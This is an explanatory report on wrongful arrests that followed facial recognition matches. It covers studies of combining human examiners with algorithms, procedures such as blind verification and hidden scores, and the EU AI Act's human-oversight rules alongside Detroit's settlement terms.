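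Eyewitnesses also appeared to confirm the match to Richardson. AfroTech reports that the victim chose him from a photo lineup. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that the face match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Richardson's timecards later showed that he had been at work in North Carolina, about 400 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

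Reports differ about how long he was in jail because some count only his days in Florida. Gizmodo's *AI facial recognition software leads to false arrests ruined lives in Florida* gives a total of 83 days, 33 in North Carolina and 50 in Jacksonville. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

The fake identity card shows another way a face match can mislead. Suppose a thief puts a stranger's photograph on a forged licence. A search with that photograph may correctly find the stranger, and a reviewer may correctly confirm that the faces match. It would still be wrong to conclude that the stranger committed the theft. Better algorithms and examiners can't prevent this error, because the face comparison is correct. Investigators have to establish separately that the person in the picture committed the crime.

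In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. Her case became public in March 2026, and the ACLU places it in the same pattern of a false match followed by a visual confirmation. Police wanted several people on the ACLU's list, including Lipps, for crimes committed far from where they lived. Randal Quran Reid was arrested in Georgia on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and Maryland police sought Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

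Investigators should be less confident in a match when the candidate lives far from the crime. A face search does not factor in where people live, so searching a large gallery can return a look-alike from anywhere the gallery covers. People who live or work nearby probably commit most local crimes. A distant candidate may still be guilty, since people travel, but the match needs stronger support from evidence that places the person at the scene. In the cases of Mayfield, Dillon and Richardson, the contrary evidence mostly concerned where the suspect had been.

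### A match as only a lead

Police often answer criticism of these arrests by saying that a match is only a lead and that officers must investigate further. Jacksonville Beach had a written policy saying this. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a Florida database of more than 38 million images, said that search results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause from a search result alone.

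The rule is sensible, and following it properly would probably have cleared Dillon. But it did not clearly forbid what the detective did, because he had not relied on the search result alone. He also had the manager's identification. Jacksonville Beach told its officers to make their "own identity determination" without explaining what evidence would support one, so an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough. In Richardson's case, prosecutors likewise treated the score and the eyewitnesses as separate grounds for an arrest.

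The rule also depends on how the lead reaches the detective. If a colleague calls it a 93% match without mentioning the other candidates, the lead sounds more like a laboratory result than a tip. The ACLU believes the sergeant's email about Dillon contained no warning that the result was only a lead.

Corroboration is useful to the extent that it would be unlikely if the suspect were an innocent look-alike. A payment record, a phone location or stolen property in the suspect's home is therefore far more useful than another person's opinion of the face. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face match followed by a lineup.

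### What the number of known cases can show

By July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect face recognition result. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. FAS had reported at least nine such arrests by March. New disclosures explain part of the difference, since Williams's case became public in April and Richardson's in June. The two organisations may also have applied different criteria.

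It is not entirely clear even who the 15 are. The complaint names 15 people, including Dillon, but one is Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the complaint does not claim that anyone has proved him right.

The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Williams's took almost five years. Someone without timecards or a distant home may never be able to show that the match was wrong, and a defendant who does not know that police used face recognition has little reason to challenge it.

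The 15 cases also come from an unknown number of searches or arrests. If police across the country had made 20,000 arrests with face recognition, including the 2,878 in New York, the 15 known errors would be fewer than one per thousand arrests. That rate would be a minimum because it leaves out undiscovered errors. The cases prove that the safeguards can fail, but nobody can calculate how often without knowing the total number of searches or arrests.

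A similar gap affects the figure for lineups. If a witness rejects a look-alike, the police usually drop the lead and nobody hears about it, so the known cases are almost all failures. Witnesses confirmed the false match in more than half of those cases, but the rate among all false matches is unknown. To measure that rate, police would have to record every lineup that followed a face search, including those in which the witness chose a filler or nobody, and later establish which suspects were innocent.

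## When combining people and algorithms reduces error

The reviewer of a candidate list starts from the algorithm's answer. An agency can instead have the person and the algorithm judge the same images separately and then average their ratings. Researchers call this fusion. Edakoth and colleagues describe it as pooled work, in contrast to sequential work, in which the reviewer has to wait for the algorithm's decision.

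The distinction matters because people who see an algorithm's answer usually remain less accurate than the algorithm alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed Carragher and Hancock's five experiments and compared participants' performance with the predictions of several statistical models of joint decision making. Participants performed most like the least efficient models. Carragher and colleagues point out that the large gains in earlier research came from combining independent answers. Fusion combines the two ratings by a fixed rule, so nobody has to decide when to defer to the algorithm.

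### How averaging corrects errors

Suppose a person and an algorithm rate three pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and any rating above zero counts as "same".

| Pair | Truth | Person | Algorithm | Average | Result of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different people | −3 | +1 | −1 | Correct |
| 2 | Same person | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | Correct |
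| 3 | Different people | +1 | +3 | +2 | Wrong |

The person and the algorithm each judge only one pair correctly, but their average is right about two. On the first pair, the person's firm rejection outweighs the algorithm's weak false match. On the second, the algorithm's correct answer outweighs the person's doubt. Averaging cannot help with the third pair because both mistake two similar-looking people for the same person.

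The strength of each rating matters as much as its direction. If the person had rated the first pair −1, the average would have been zero, which favors neither answer. Averaging works best when people and algorithms tend to be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

An algorithm's similarity scores first have to be put on the same scale as the human ratings. For a seven-point scale, a linear formula does this:

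scaled score = −3 + 6 × (*s* − *s*min) ÷ (*s*max − *s*min)

Here *s* is the score for one pair, and *s*min and *s*max are the lowest and highest scores in the set. The lowest score becomes −3, the highest becomes +3, and a score halfway between them becomes 0. The result depends on which pairs are in the set, so a single extreme score can shift all the others. An agency would need to fix *s*min and *s*max in advance, using a representative collection of images.

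### Examiners combined with algorithms

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early test of fusion with professionals. The researchers gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of faces, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. The students among them took the test in one session, while everyone else had three months and could use image software.

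The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. The test allowed 96 such comparisons (12 × 8), so an AUC of 0.93 means about seven were in the wrong order.

| Group | Number of people | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
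| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96, from oldest to newest. The newest was slightly better than the median examiner, though 35% of the examiners beat it. Individual ability varied widely, and every group of face specialists had at least one member who scored below the median student.

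When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with the newest algorithm's scores, the median AUC rose to 1.0. This was better than averaging two examiners' ratings, and it took four examiners to reach the same median without an algorithm. Ten students together reached only 0.88. The oldest algorithm did not improve an examiner's accuracy.

Phillips and colleagues found that an examiner gained more from the newest algorithm than from a second examiner, and concluded that people and algorithms have different strengths. But the newest algorithm was also more accurate than most examiners, which could explain the larger gain. The 2016 algorithm provides better evidence. Its AUC was only 0.76, yet adding it to an examiner helped about as much as adding a second examiner, whose AUC was typically 0.93. An algorithm that much less accurate could help as much only if its errors overlapped less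 with the first examiner's than the second examiner's errors did.

The combination could still make mistakes in casework despite its median AUC of 1.0. The test had only eight different-person pairs, so a perfect result is statistically compatible with errors on up to about 31% of such pairs. Even with a perfect ranking, an agency would have to decide which ratings to treat as a match. The researchers also chose the pairs partly because they were hard for people and for algorithms from 2006, so the test did not consist of false matches that the newer algorithms had picked out of a gallery.

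### Similar accuracy by different methods

A 2023 study examined why fusion might work, using a 2018 proficiency test from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. Examiners and laboratories from 14 countries in Europe, Africa, Oceania and the Middle East had taken the test, which had 20 pairs of faces, 7 of which showed different people. Average AUC was 0.91 for 16 forensic examiners, 0.88 for 37 super-recognisers and 0.88 for 10 open-source neural networks, with no significant differences among these groups. The 106 people without relevant experience averaged 0.76.

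The examiners and super-recognisers reached this accuracy in different ways. Examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, while super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. In a separate test, examiners did no better than students with a two-second limit, but did better than them with 30 seconds. Super-recognisers were already highly accurate after two seconds. Examiners seem to depend on comparing individual features slowly, while super-recognisers rely more on a rapid overall impression.

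Nautilus' *Forensic Facial Specialists Can Identify People Using Just a Couple Facial Features* describes a later experiment on this feature-by-feature skill. Twenty-seven specialists employed by the US government had to match a covered face to one of two similar faces, uncovering as few features as possible. They were right 90% of the time after uncovering one or two. They most often uncovered the ears first and then adapted to the particular face. Guessing would have been right half the time. Because the specialists knew that one of the two faces was correct, the experiment did not test whether they would reject a look-alike when the true match is missing.

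The two human groups in the 2023 research also made different kinds of errors. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' mistakes were highly confident "same person" answers to pairs of different people, while the examiners made no such mistakes. The examiners answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time, and the super-recognisers almost never did. The super-recognisers' confident false matches conflict with the evidence Howard and colleagues cite that super-recognisers are reluctant to say "same" on difficult pairs. An agency should therefore not assume that super-recognisers will prevent false matches just because they are accurate on average.

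The neural networks differed most from people on pairs that showed two different people. The pairs that looked more alike to people tended to receive lower similarity scores from the networks, with an average correlation of −0.19. Edakoth and colleagues found that people accepted false matches more often when algorithms had scored them higher, whereas a general negative correlation would make the highest-scoring false matches easy for people to spot. The correlation is weak evidence about the look-alikes that a large gallery search returns, because it rests on only seven pairs, which the designers had chosen to be hard for professionals, and the networks were not the commercial products that Edakoth and colleagues tested.

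University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that a much larger study by David Dobolyi and Ahmed Abbasi also found that people and algorithms generally agreed about which faces were similar. Nearly 4,000 participants took a face recognition test, and those with higher scores agreed more closely with the algorithms, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). This suggests a limit to fusion, because the most accurate reviewers may also share more of the algorithm's errors. That is an inference, since two judges can agree on how similar most faces are and still misjudge different pairs.

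Combining judgments still raised accuracy in the 2023 research. Averages that included both people and networks reached AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99 and almost always beat averages of people only or networks only. Combining several networks helped less, probably because developers had trained them on similar photographs in similar ways. The researchers warn against teaching people to judge faces the way algorithms do, since people would then be less likely to notice the algorithms' errors.

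### How large an accuracy gap fusion can tolerate

Averaging gives a poor judge's answers as much weight as a good one's, so the result can be less accurate than the better judge alone. An experiment published in 2025 measured when this happens. Seventy-three people, from students to professional examiners, rated 84 pairs of faces. The researchers rescaled an algorithm's scores and averaged them with each person's ratings. They then compared the AUC of each combination with the AUC of the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was higher.

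Fusion helped less when the person and the algorithm differed more in accuracy (a correlation of −0.90). The algorithm's accuracy was the same in every combination, and most people were less accurate than it, so the correlation mainly means that more accurate people improved the average more.

The researchers found that the best cutoff was a gap of 0.092 in AUC between the person and the algorithm. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.947, so its scores were worth averaging with those of anyone who reached about 0.855. For less accurate people, the rule was to use the algorithm's answer alone. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 184 people and 20 pairs from the 2018 study, using the newest of the four algorithms.

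| | 73 people, 84 pairs | 184 people, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, AUC | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the algorithm, mean AUC | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people within the cutoff averaged with it, mean AUC | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Best cutoff for the accuracy gap | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Lowest human AUC within the cutoff | 0.855 | 0.770 |

On the 84-pair test, average accuracy was only slightly higher with selective fusion than with fusing everyone. Selective fusion mainly helped by preventing the worst results. When everyone was fused, 18 of the 73 combinations were less accurate than the algorithm alone, and the lowest AUC was 0.874. With selective fusion, none fell below the algorithm's 0.947. On the 20-pair test, which included many people with low scores, fusing everyone produced lower average accuracy than using the algorithm alone.

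The cutoffs are specific to these tests and algorithms. If an agency had applied the first test's cutoff of 0.092 to the second, it would have excluded people with AUCs between 0.770 and 0.866, whose ratings were still worth including. The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data they used to measure the gains, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller with new people and faces. An agency can apply such a rule only if it has tested its reviewers on pairs with known answers.

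A simple model explains why the cutoff varies. Let *d*₁ be the algorithm's sensitivity and *d*₂ the person's. Assume that both sets of ratings contain the same amount of random variation, and let *r* be the correlation between the two variations. The average then has a sensitivity of

(*d*₁ + *d*₂) ÷ √[2(1 + *r*)]

If the algorithm's sensitivity is 3, the person's is 2 and their variations are unrelated, the average has a sensitivity of about 3.5, which is better than either alone. If the person's sensitivity is only 1, the average's falls to 2.8, below the algorithm's own 3. If *r* is 0.5, averaging with the person whose sensitivity is 2 also gives a lower result than the algorithm alone, at 2.9. In general, equal averaging helps only if the person's sensitivity is at least 41% of the algorithm's when the variations are unrelated, and at least 73% when *r* is 0.5.

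When the variations are unrelated, the model predicts that the lowest useful human AUC is about 0.76 in the 20-pair test, close to the 0.77 the researchers found. In the 84-pair test it predicts 0.75, well below the actual 0.855. One explanation is that the same pairs tended to be difficult for both people and the algorithm in that test, but differences in how people used the rating scale could also explain the gap.

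The cutoff also assumes that both ratings get equal weight. If the variations are unrelated and each rating's weight is proportional to its judge's sensitivity, the combination has a sensitivity of √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²). The rating from the person with a sensitivity of 1 would then count a third as much as the algorithm's, and adding it would raise sensitivity from 3 to about 3.2. A reviewer outside the cutoff may therefore still contribute, but their rating should count for less than the algorithm's.

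### The case for leaving the comparison to the algorithm

The 2025 result favours using the algorithm alone when a reviewer is much less accurate than the algorithm and the agency cannot reliably weight the reviewer's rating. The figures from Edakoth and colleagues strengthen this argument, because a stricter threshold may remove more false matches than an untrained reviewer does.

Suppose an algorithm's threshold allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons, and the algorithm gives an agency 1,000 false matches and 1,000 true ones. Reviewers who accept 21% of the false matches and 67% of the true ones leave 210 false identifications and discard 330 true matches. If the agency instead stops using reviewers and tightens the threshold to allow one false match in 1,000,000 comparisons, about 100 false matches remain. It would lose at most about ten true matches, since the four products in the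 study missed no more than 1% even at the stricter setting.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because the false matches in the study had especially high scores and the true ones especially low scores. With a poor surveillance image, a stricter threshold could also discard many true matches. But for good photographs, an agency that wants fewer false identifications should consider a stricter threshold before relying on untrained reviewers.

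The agency could also change the threshold and keep the reviewers. Reviewers rejected 79% of even the hardest false matches in the study, so removing the reviewers without changing the threshold would make false identifications nearly five times as common. AUC also doesn't account for the fact that a false identification can do much more harm than a missed one. If an agency acts only when the algorithm and the reviewer both answer "same", even a weak reviewer removes some false identifications, but also rejects some true matches.

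Averaging would weaken this protection in a gallery search with a threshold, where the reviewer sees only candidates with high scores. If a candidate has a scaled score of +3, the reviewer's firmest rejection brings the average down only to zero, and at +2 a rating of −2 does the same. An agency that treated every average above zero as a match would overrule most objections. It would need a much higher cutoff, set using its own search results. The fusion experiments apply more directly to checks in which the algorithm has not selected the pair, such as comparing a passport applicant with the photograph in an earlier passport.

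### Evidence and responsibility beyond the face

Even a perfect face comparison would not settle whether police should arrest someone, because it does not show where the suspect was or how a photograph got onto a forged identity card. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* describes Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail on a Maryland warrant, though her lawyers say she had never been to the state. The article proposes asking what reliable evidence would connect a suspect to the offence without the algorithm's suggestion.

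An agency could leave the face comparison to an algorithm and still require a detective to find such evidence. The reasons for removing a weak human comparison therefore don't justify letting software decide whether to arrest someone.

Live alerts also need a human decision, even when the false alert rate per face is tiny. In the Western Australian trial, eight of the 209 alerts were incorrect, according to Eurasia Review. That is fewer than one in 100,000 of the faces scanned, but nearly 4% of the alerts. Officers can often catch such errors by talking to the person.

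Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. Forensic examiners can document their reasons and answer questions about them in court, whereas Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that there are no real explanations for why an AI system makes a particular decision. Fusion makes a decision harder to explain if the agency keeps only the average, because the average doesn't show which features it was based on. Keeping the examiner's separate rating and notes would avoid this.

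However, a reviewer's signature does not make the comparison more accurate. If the reviewer approves almost everything, the agency can blame the reviewer for mistakes, but the review does little to protect the suspect. Dobolyi argues that agencies should measure how good a person is at the task, just as they would test an AI model. Managers can also be held responsible for choosing the algorithm, threshold and gallery, since these choices may affect more cases than any single reviewer's decision.

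### What better algorithms may change

The fusion experiments did not use false matches selected by current commercial algorithms, so applying their results to those systems is an inference. A better algorithm widens the accuracy gap between it and the person and leaves less room for improvement. In the simple model, equal averaging improves on an algorithm with an AUC of 0.999 only if the person's AUC is above about 0.90 when the variations are unrelated, or about 0.99 when *r* is 0.5. The median examiner in 2018, with an AUC of 0.93, would meet the first threshold but not the second, although AUCs from different sets of faces are not strictly comparable.

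People and algorithms may also share more of the errors that remain. The pairs that an algorithm still falsely matches at a strict threshold look more alike to people, so *r* may be higher for these pairs than in an ordinary test. If so, fusion would help least with the mistakes that most need correcting. It probably helps more with poor or unusual images, where algorithms lose accuracy and a trained examiner may find a usable detail, but blurred images also make human judgement worse.

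Researchers could settle much of this by collecting false matches from current products, mixing them with true matches with similar scores, and asking examiners to rate the pairs without seeing the scores. They could choose the weights and cutoff on one set of faces and test them on another. A useful study would report the share of false matches each arrangement accepts and the share of true matches it rejects, because an arrangement can have a high AUC and still perform poorly on the few look-alikes that lead to wrongful arrests.

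## Procedures and laws for an independent human check

Fusion requires the reviewer to give a rating without knowing the algorithm's answer. Many face search systems prevent this by showing the reviewer each candidate's score and criminal record from the start. An agency can change what reviewers see, and when they see it, without changing the algorithm. FAS thinks better rules for users would be much easier to introduce in the near term than algorithms without demographic bias.

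The measures in this table target different kinds of dependence, so an agency that adopts only one leaves the others in place.

| Measure | Dependence it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the verdict | The verdict shifts the reviewer's criterion | A second decision on each pair |
| Hiding scores and shuffling lists | Rank and score steer attention and answers | Loss of useful information |
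| Linear sequential unmasking | The candidate's image changes how the examiner reads the probe | More documentation and new software |
| Blind verification | The first examiner's answer sways the second | A second full examination |
| Inserting known non-matches | Reviewers come to expect a match | Extra comparisons and careful record-keeping |
| Selecting and training reviewers | Reviewers struggle with the same look-alikes as the algorithm | Regular testing, and fewer eligible staff |

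### Judging before seeing the algorithm's answer

At a border gate, the officer could compare the traveller with the passport photograph and record an answer before seeing the gate's result, so that the result cannot influence that first answer. Hua and colleagues used this order in their time-pressure experiment. Seeing the system's result raised average accuracy but lowered it on the pairs the system got wrong.

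An agency that counts only the first answer therefore loses some average accuracy, while one that lets officers revise their answers allows the bias to affect the result again. An agency could instead keep both answers and send disagreements to an examiner. This would create a lot of work for examiners if the reviewers were like Hua's participants, who disagreed with the system on about a third of pairs, but more accurate reviewers would refer fewer pairs.

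This method can't make a gallery search fully independent, because the reviewer knows that the algorithm selected every face on the list, even if the screen shows no scores. To hide that fact, the agency would have to mix in faces that the algorithm did not select for that search.

### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

Caroline Gibb and John Riemen write in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) that the Dutch police were considering whether to remove the scores from their fingerprint system's results and shuffle the candidates, but had not yet done so. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka say the most cautious approach is to remove the scores and biographical details and shuffle the candidates. Removing a criminal record does not impair the comparison.

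Hiding the rank is harder to justify, because true matches are usually ranked first. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, the algorithm ranks the right person first in 270 and second in 10. Suppose the right person appears lower on a list of ten in another 10. An examiner with a d′ of 2 who sets the ideal criterion for each rank makes about 188 correct identifications and 50 false ones.

On a shuffled list, every candidate has the same 2.9% chance of being the right person, and the ideal criterion is about 1.76. The same examiner then makes about 65 correct identifications and 28 false ones. Shuffling nearly halves the false identifications but also removes almost two-thirds of the correct ones, so the share of identifications that are wrong rises from 21% to 30%.

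The example probably overstates the loss. It assumes that the examiner judges each candidate separately, but an examiner who sees all ten can look for the one that stands out. It also treats the rank as new information, although the algorithm derives it partly from features the examiner can see.

A better answer to the objection is that the agency can hide the rank from the examiner and still combine it with the examiner's recorded answer by a fixed rule, as in fusion. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest revealing the scores after the user has recorded a decision and requiring the user to document any change. This would not necessarily prevent bias, but a supervisor could see when a score had changed someone's mind.

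Rank and scores had inconsistent effects on examiners' final answers in the experiments, so it is unclear whether hiding this information would reduce errors. A direct test would give examiners the same candidate lists with the scores shown, hidden or delayed, and count both false identifications and missed matches.

### Unmasking the evidence in stages

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner analyses the probe alone and records what is visible before seeing the candidate. Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021 that also covers other information in the case. Under it, examiners avoid information irrelevant to their decision, and they minimise, delay and document relevant information that could bias them.

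Dutch fingerprint examiners mark each feature of a latent print in green, yellow or red, depending on how confident they are in it. The software locks this analysis before it displays the database print. Examiners can still add features during the comparison, but they must mark them in blue to show that they found them using the database print.

In the Mayfield case, the FBI examiner changed five of his seven original minutiae after seeing Mayfield's print, then added others. The Dutch procedure would have preserved the seven original markings and shown the later ones in blue, so a verifier could have asked why so much of the match depended on the later ones. It would not have stopped the examiner from reasoning backward from Mayfield's print, or removed the real resemblance between the two fingers.

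A face reviewer could likewise describe in writing the ears, scars and moles visible in the probe before opening the candidate list. If a blurred still shows only two usable features, everyone who later relies on the match could see that limitation in the record.

Gibb and Riemen propose the Dutch system, which Riemen manages, as a benchmark, but they do not compare error rates before and after its introduction. The main support for sequential unmasking is therefore how errors like the Mayfield identification happened, not a measured reduction in false identifications.

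### Blind verification

In ordinary ACE-V, the second examiner often knows what the first one decided. Gibb and Riemen describe how remarks at the handover, such as "here is an easy identification", can add to the pressure to agree. A junior examiner may also hesitate to contradict a respected senior colleague.

The Dutch police replace this step with two separate examinations. After an examiner finds a likely match on the candidate list, two others each carry out a full analysis, comparison and evaluation. They do not know who else has examined the print or with what result, and they never work on cases from their own region. If they disagree, three more examiners study the print and discuss it, with no permanent leader. If those three cannot agree, the most cautious opinion prevails.

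As many as eight examiners can work on a single print. To save labour, the fingerprint staff first ask the police forensic unit whether the final stage is necessary. Often it is not, because other prints have already identified the same person.

The blinding is also incomplete. The software sends a print to the two examiners only after a colleague has reported a likely match, so anyone who knows the workflow can infer the earlier answer. The agency could prevent this by mixing in pairs that the colleague had rejected.

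Still, Dutch examiners do disagree. A screenshot of the work queues shows 12 prints waiting because two examiners had reached different conclusions. One screenshot can't establish how often they disagree, but the FBI unit chief in the Mayfield case told investigators that he had not had to settle any such dispute since 2001.

The FBI-sponsored fingerprint studies indirectly support blind verification, since a second examiner working separately would probably have caught the false identifications examiners made in them. Blind verification may help less with faces found by searching a large gallery, where a look-alike who fools one reviewer is more likely to fool the next.

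The Dutch police have used such a procedure for years. *Digital capture of fingerprints in a disaster victim identification setting* describes a double-blind protocol in their fingerprint system, which they also used to help identify the victims of flight MH17. They could therefore test separate examinations and ordinary verification on prints from known sources and compare which errors each catches.

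### Inserting known non-matches

An agency can seed its reviewers' normal work with image pairs that it knows show different people. Reviewers cannot tell which pairs these are, so they have a reason to seriously consider each time whether the two images show different people. The agency also learns how often its reviewers accept look-alikes as matches, which ordinary casework almost never reveals.

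Adding one planted pair for every nine real ones raises the workload by about 11%. If reviewers accept 20 of 100 planted look-alikes, their true acceptance rate on such pairs is probably between 13% and 29%. If they accept none, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. The results are useful only if the planted faces are as hard as the algorithm's real false matches, so the agency must find them by searching a comparably large gallery. It must also ensure that nobody treats a planted face as a genuine lead.

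Dror and colleagues showed that planting test cases is practical by adding altered lists to the casework of 23 fingerprint examiners without the examiners' knowledge. It is less certain that planted pairs make reviewers more careful, because Papesh and Goldinger found the prevalence effect even when a tenth of the pairs were mismatched. Planting one mismatched pair in ten may therefore be enough to measure how often reviewers miss mismatches, but not enough to reduce those misses.

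### Selecting and training reviewers

The other measures keep information from influencing reviewers, but they do not improve reviewers' ability to tell two similar faces apart. Because this ability varies widely, agencies can select people who score high on difficult pairs. Selection requires a test with known answers and probably more than one session, because some people do well on a short test by luck.

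Training has weaker support. Stewart and Kukucka cite research that found that it had only small and inconsistent benefits for face matching. Planted pairs could give reviewers feedback on wrong answers, which they rarely get in their daily work.

Skill doesn't necessarily protect people from bias. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2019 experiment in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally, in both their impressions of a mock crime scene and their behavior there. Selection and training should therefore accompany blind procedures instead of replacing them.

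In the United States, many users had not received even basic training. A 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 5% of the FBI's users had formal training. The GAO also found that seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches without requiring training. Stewart and Kukucka describe the users who ran those searches as untrained, but some may have had training. The figures are three years old, and agencies may have trained more staff since. Attendance at a training course is also weak evidence of how many false matches a user can catch.

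### One search through a redesigned procedure

Suppose a camera films a robbery, and a detective wants to identify the robber from a still. An intake officer who knows about the case checks that the image is good enough to search and removes all other information. Reviewer A then describes the visible features of the face and any blur or shadow that limits the comparison. The software locks this description.

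The software runs the search at a fixed threshold that nobody can lower for this case. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the search ends without a lead. Otherwise, the software removes names, criminal records and scores, shuffles the candidates and adds similar-looking people who could not have committed the robbery. It also displays a reminder that the robber may not be on the list. Then A compares the faces one at a time and records an answer and reasons for each.

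If A answers "same" for one of the real candidates, the software sends the pair to a second reviewer, B. B's queue also contains planted non-matches and pairs that A rejected, so B can't infer A's answer from receiving a pair. B follows the same steps as A. The software shows the rank and score only after both reviewers have finished, and it keeps their original answers even if either reviewer has a change of mind.

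If both reviewers answer "same", the detective receives a lead. The report includes the original image, the threshold, the number of candidates and both sets of notes. If the reviewers disagree, the case goes to a trained examiner or ends as inconclusive. A detective who receives a lead must find evidence that does not depend on the face, such as a payment record or phone location, before holding a lineup or requesting a warrant.

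To illustrate what these steps could achieve, suppose A accepts 100 false matches and 810 correct ones, as in the earlier example. The percentages that follow are invented.

| Stage | False matches remaining | Correct matches remaining | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 100 | 810 | 11% |
| After B, who knows A's answer and accepts 90% of both kinds | 90 | 729 | 11% |
| After a blind B, who accepts 40% of false matches and 90% of correct ones | 40 | 729 | 5% |
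| After the blind B and independent evidence, found for 5% of innocent suspects and 60% of guilty ones | 2 | 437 | 0.5% |

B's check is almost useless when B knows A's answer. The full procedure removes nearly all the false matches, but the police can act on only a little over half of the correct matches that A accepted. The others can remain open as leads, though some offenders will escape. An agency that uses this procedure has to accept this openly and should not lower its standards when a case is urgent.

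Independent evidence is also the only step that works when the face comparison is correct but the conclusion is wrong. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes the arrest of a supermarket assistant manager. A sex offender had copied two of the manager's photographs from Facebook and used them on a dating app. To clear the manager, police needed evidence of who controlled the dating app account.

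### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the output too much, which the law calls automation bias.

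Awareness is a weak safeguard, since a warning did not stop the labels from affecting Fysh and Bindemann's participants. A developer might try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which gives a regulator grounds to ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors.

Under a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" an identification before an organisation acts on it. The rule covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by searching a database. It does not cover a passport gate that only checks a traveller's claimed identity.

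"Separately" could mean that neither person knows the other's answer, but the article doesn't explicitly require this. Recital 73, which explains the rule's purpose, makes that reading less likely. Under the recital, the two people may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically. The recital does not mention hiding the score or the first person's answer.

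Two officers could therefore see the same score, one after the other, and each press a button to confirm the match. This would probably meet the formal requirement, although a court could decide that an officer who merely repeats a colleague's answer has not verified anything. In the numerical example, 90 false matches remain under the first interpretation and 40 under the second.

The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. The other requirements of Article 14 still apply, but the exception covers the agencies whose mistakes can lead most directly to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

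Even where the exception applies, Article 26 of the same law bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a search of recorded images. As in Jacksonville Beach, however, the word "solely" leaves room for police to treat a lineup of look-alikes as the additional evidence.

### When the European rules take effect

As of October 2026, no agency had to comply with Article 14. The rules for remote biometric identification were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. EU legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

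Systems already in use have longer to comply. Those in service before December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force could therefore keep using an existing face search system that doesn't comply for almost three years after the rules take effect for new ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and border crossings, have until 31 December 2030.

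The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who used AI understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. The two people who confirm a remote identification must still have the necessary training, but the law sets no minimum score for telling look-alikes apart.

### The Detroit settlement

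Detroit's rules are more specific. They come from the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest for shoplifting. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 without admitting liability, according to White (2024) in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce it until June 2028.

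The police may search only still images, and only when investigating homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion. The shoplifting case against Williams would no longer qualify. Staff must reject images whose quality is too poor, and a second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead.

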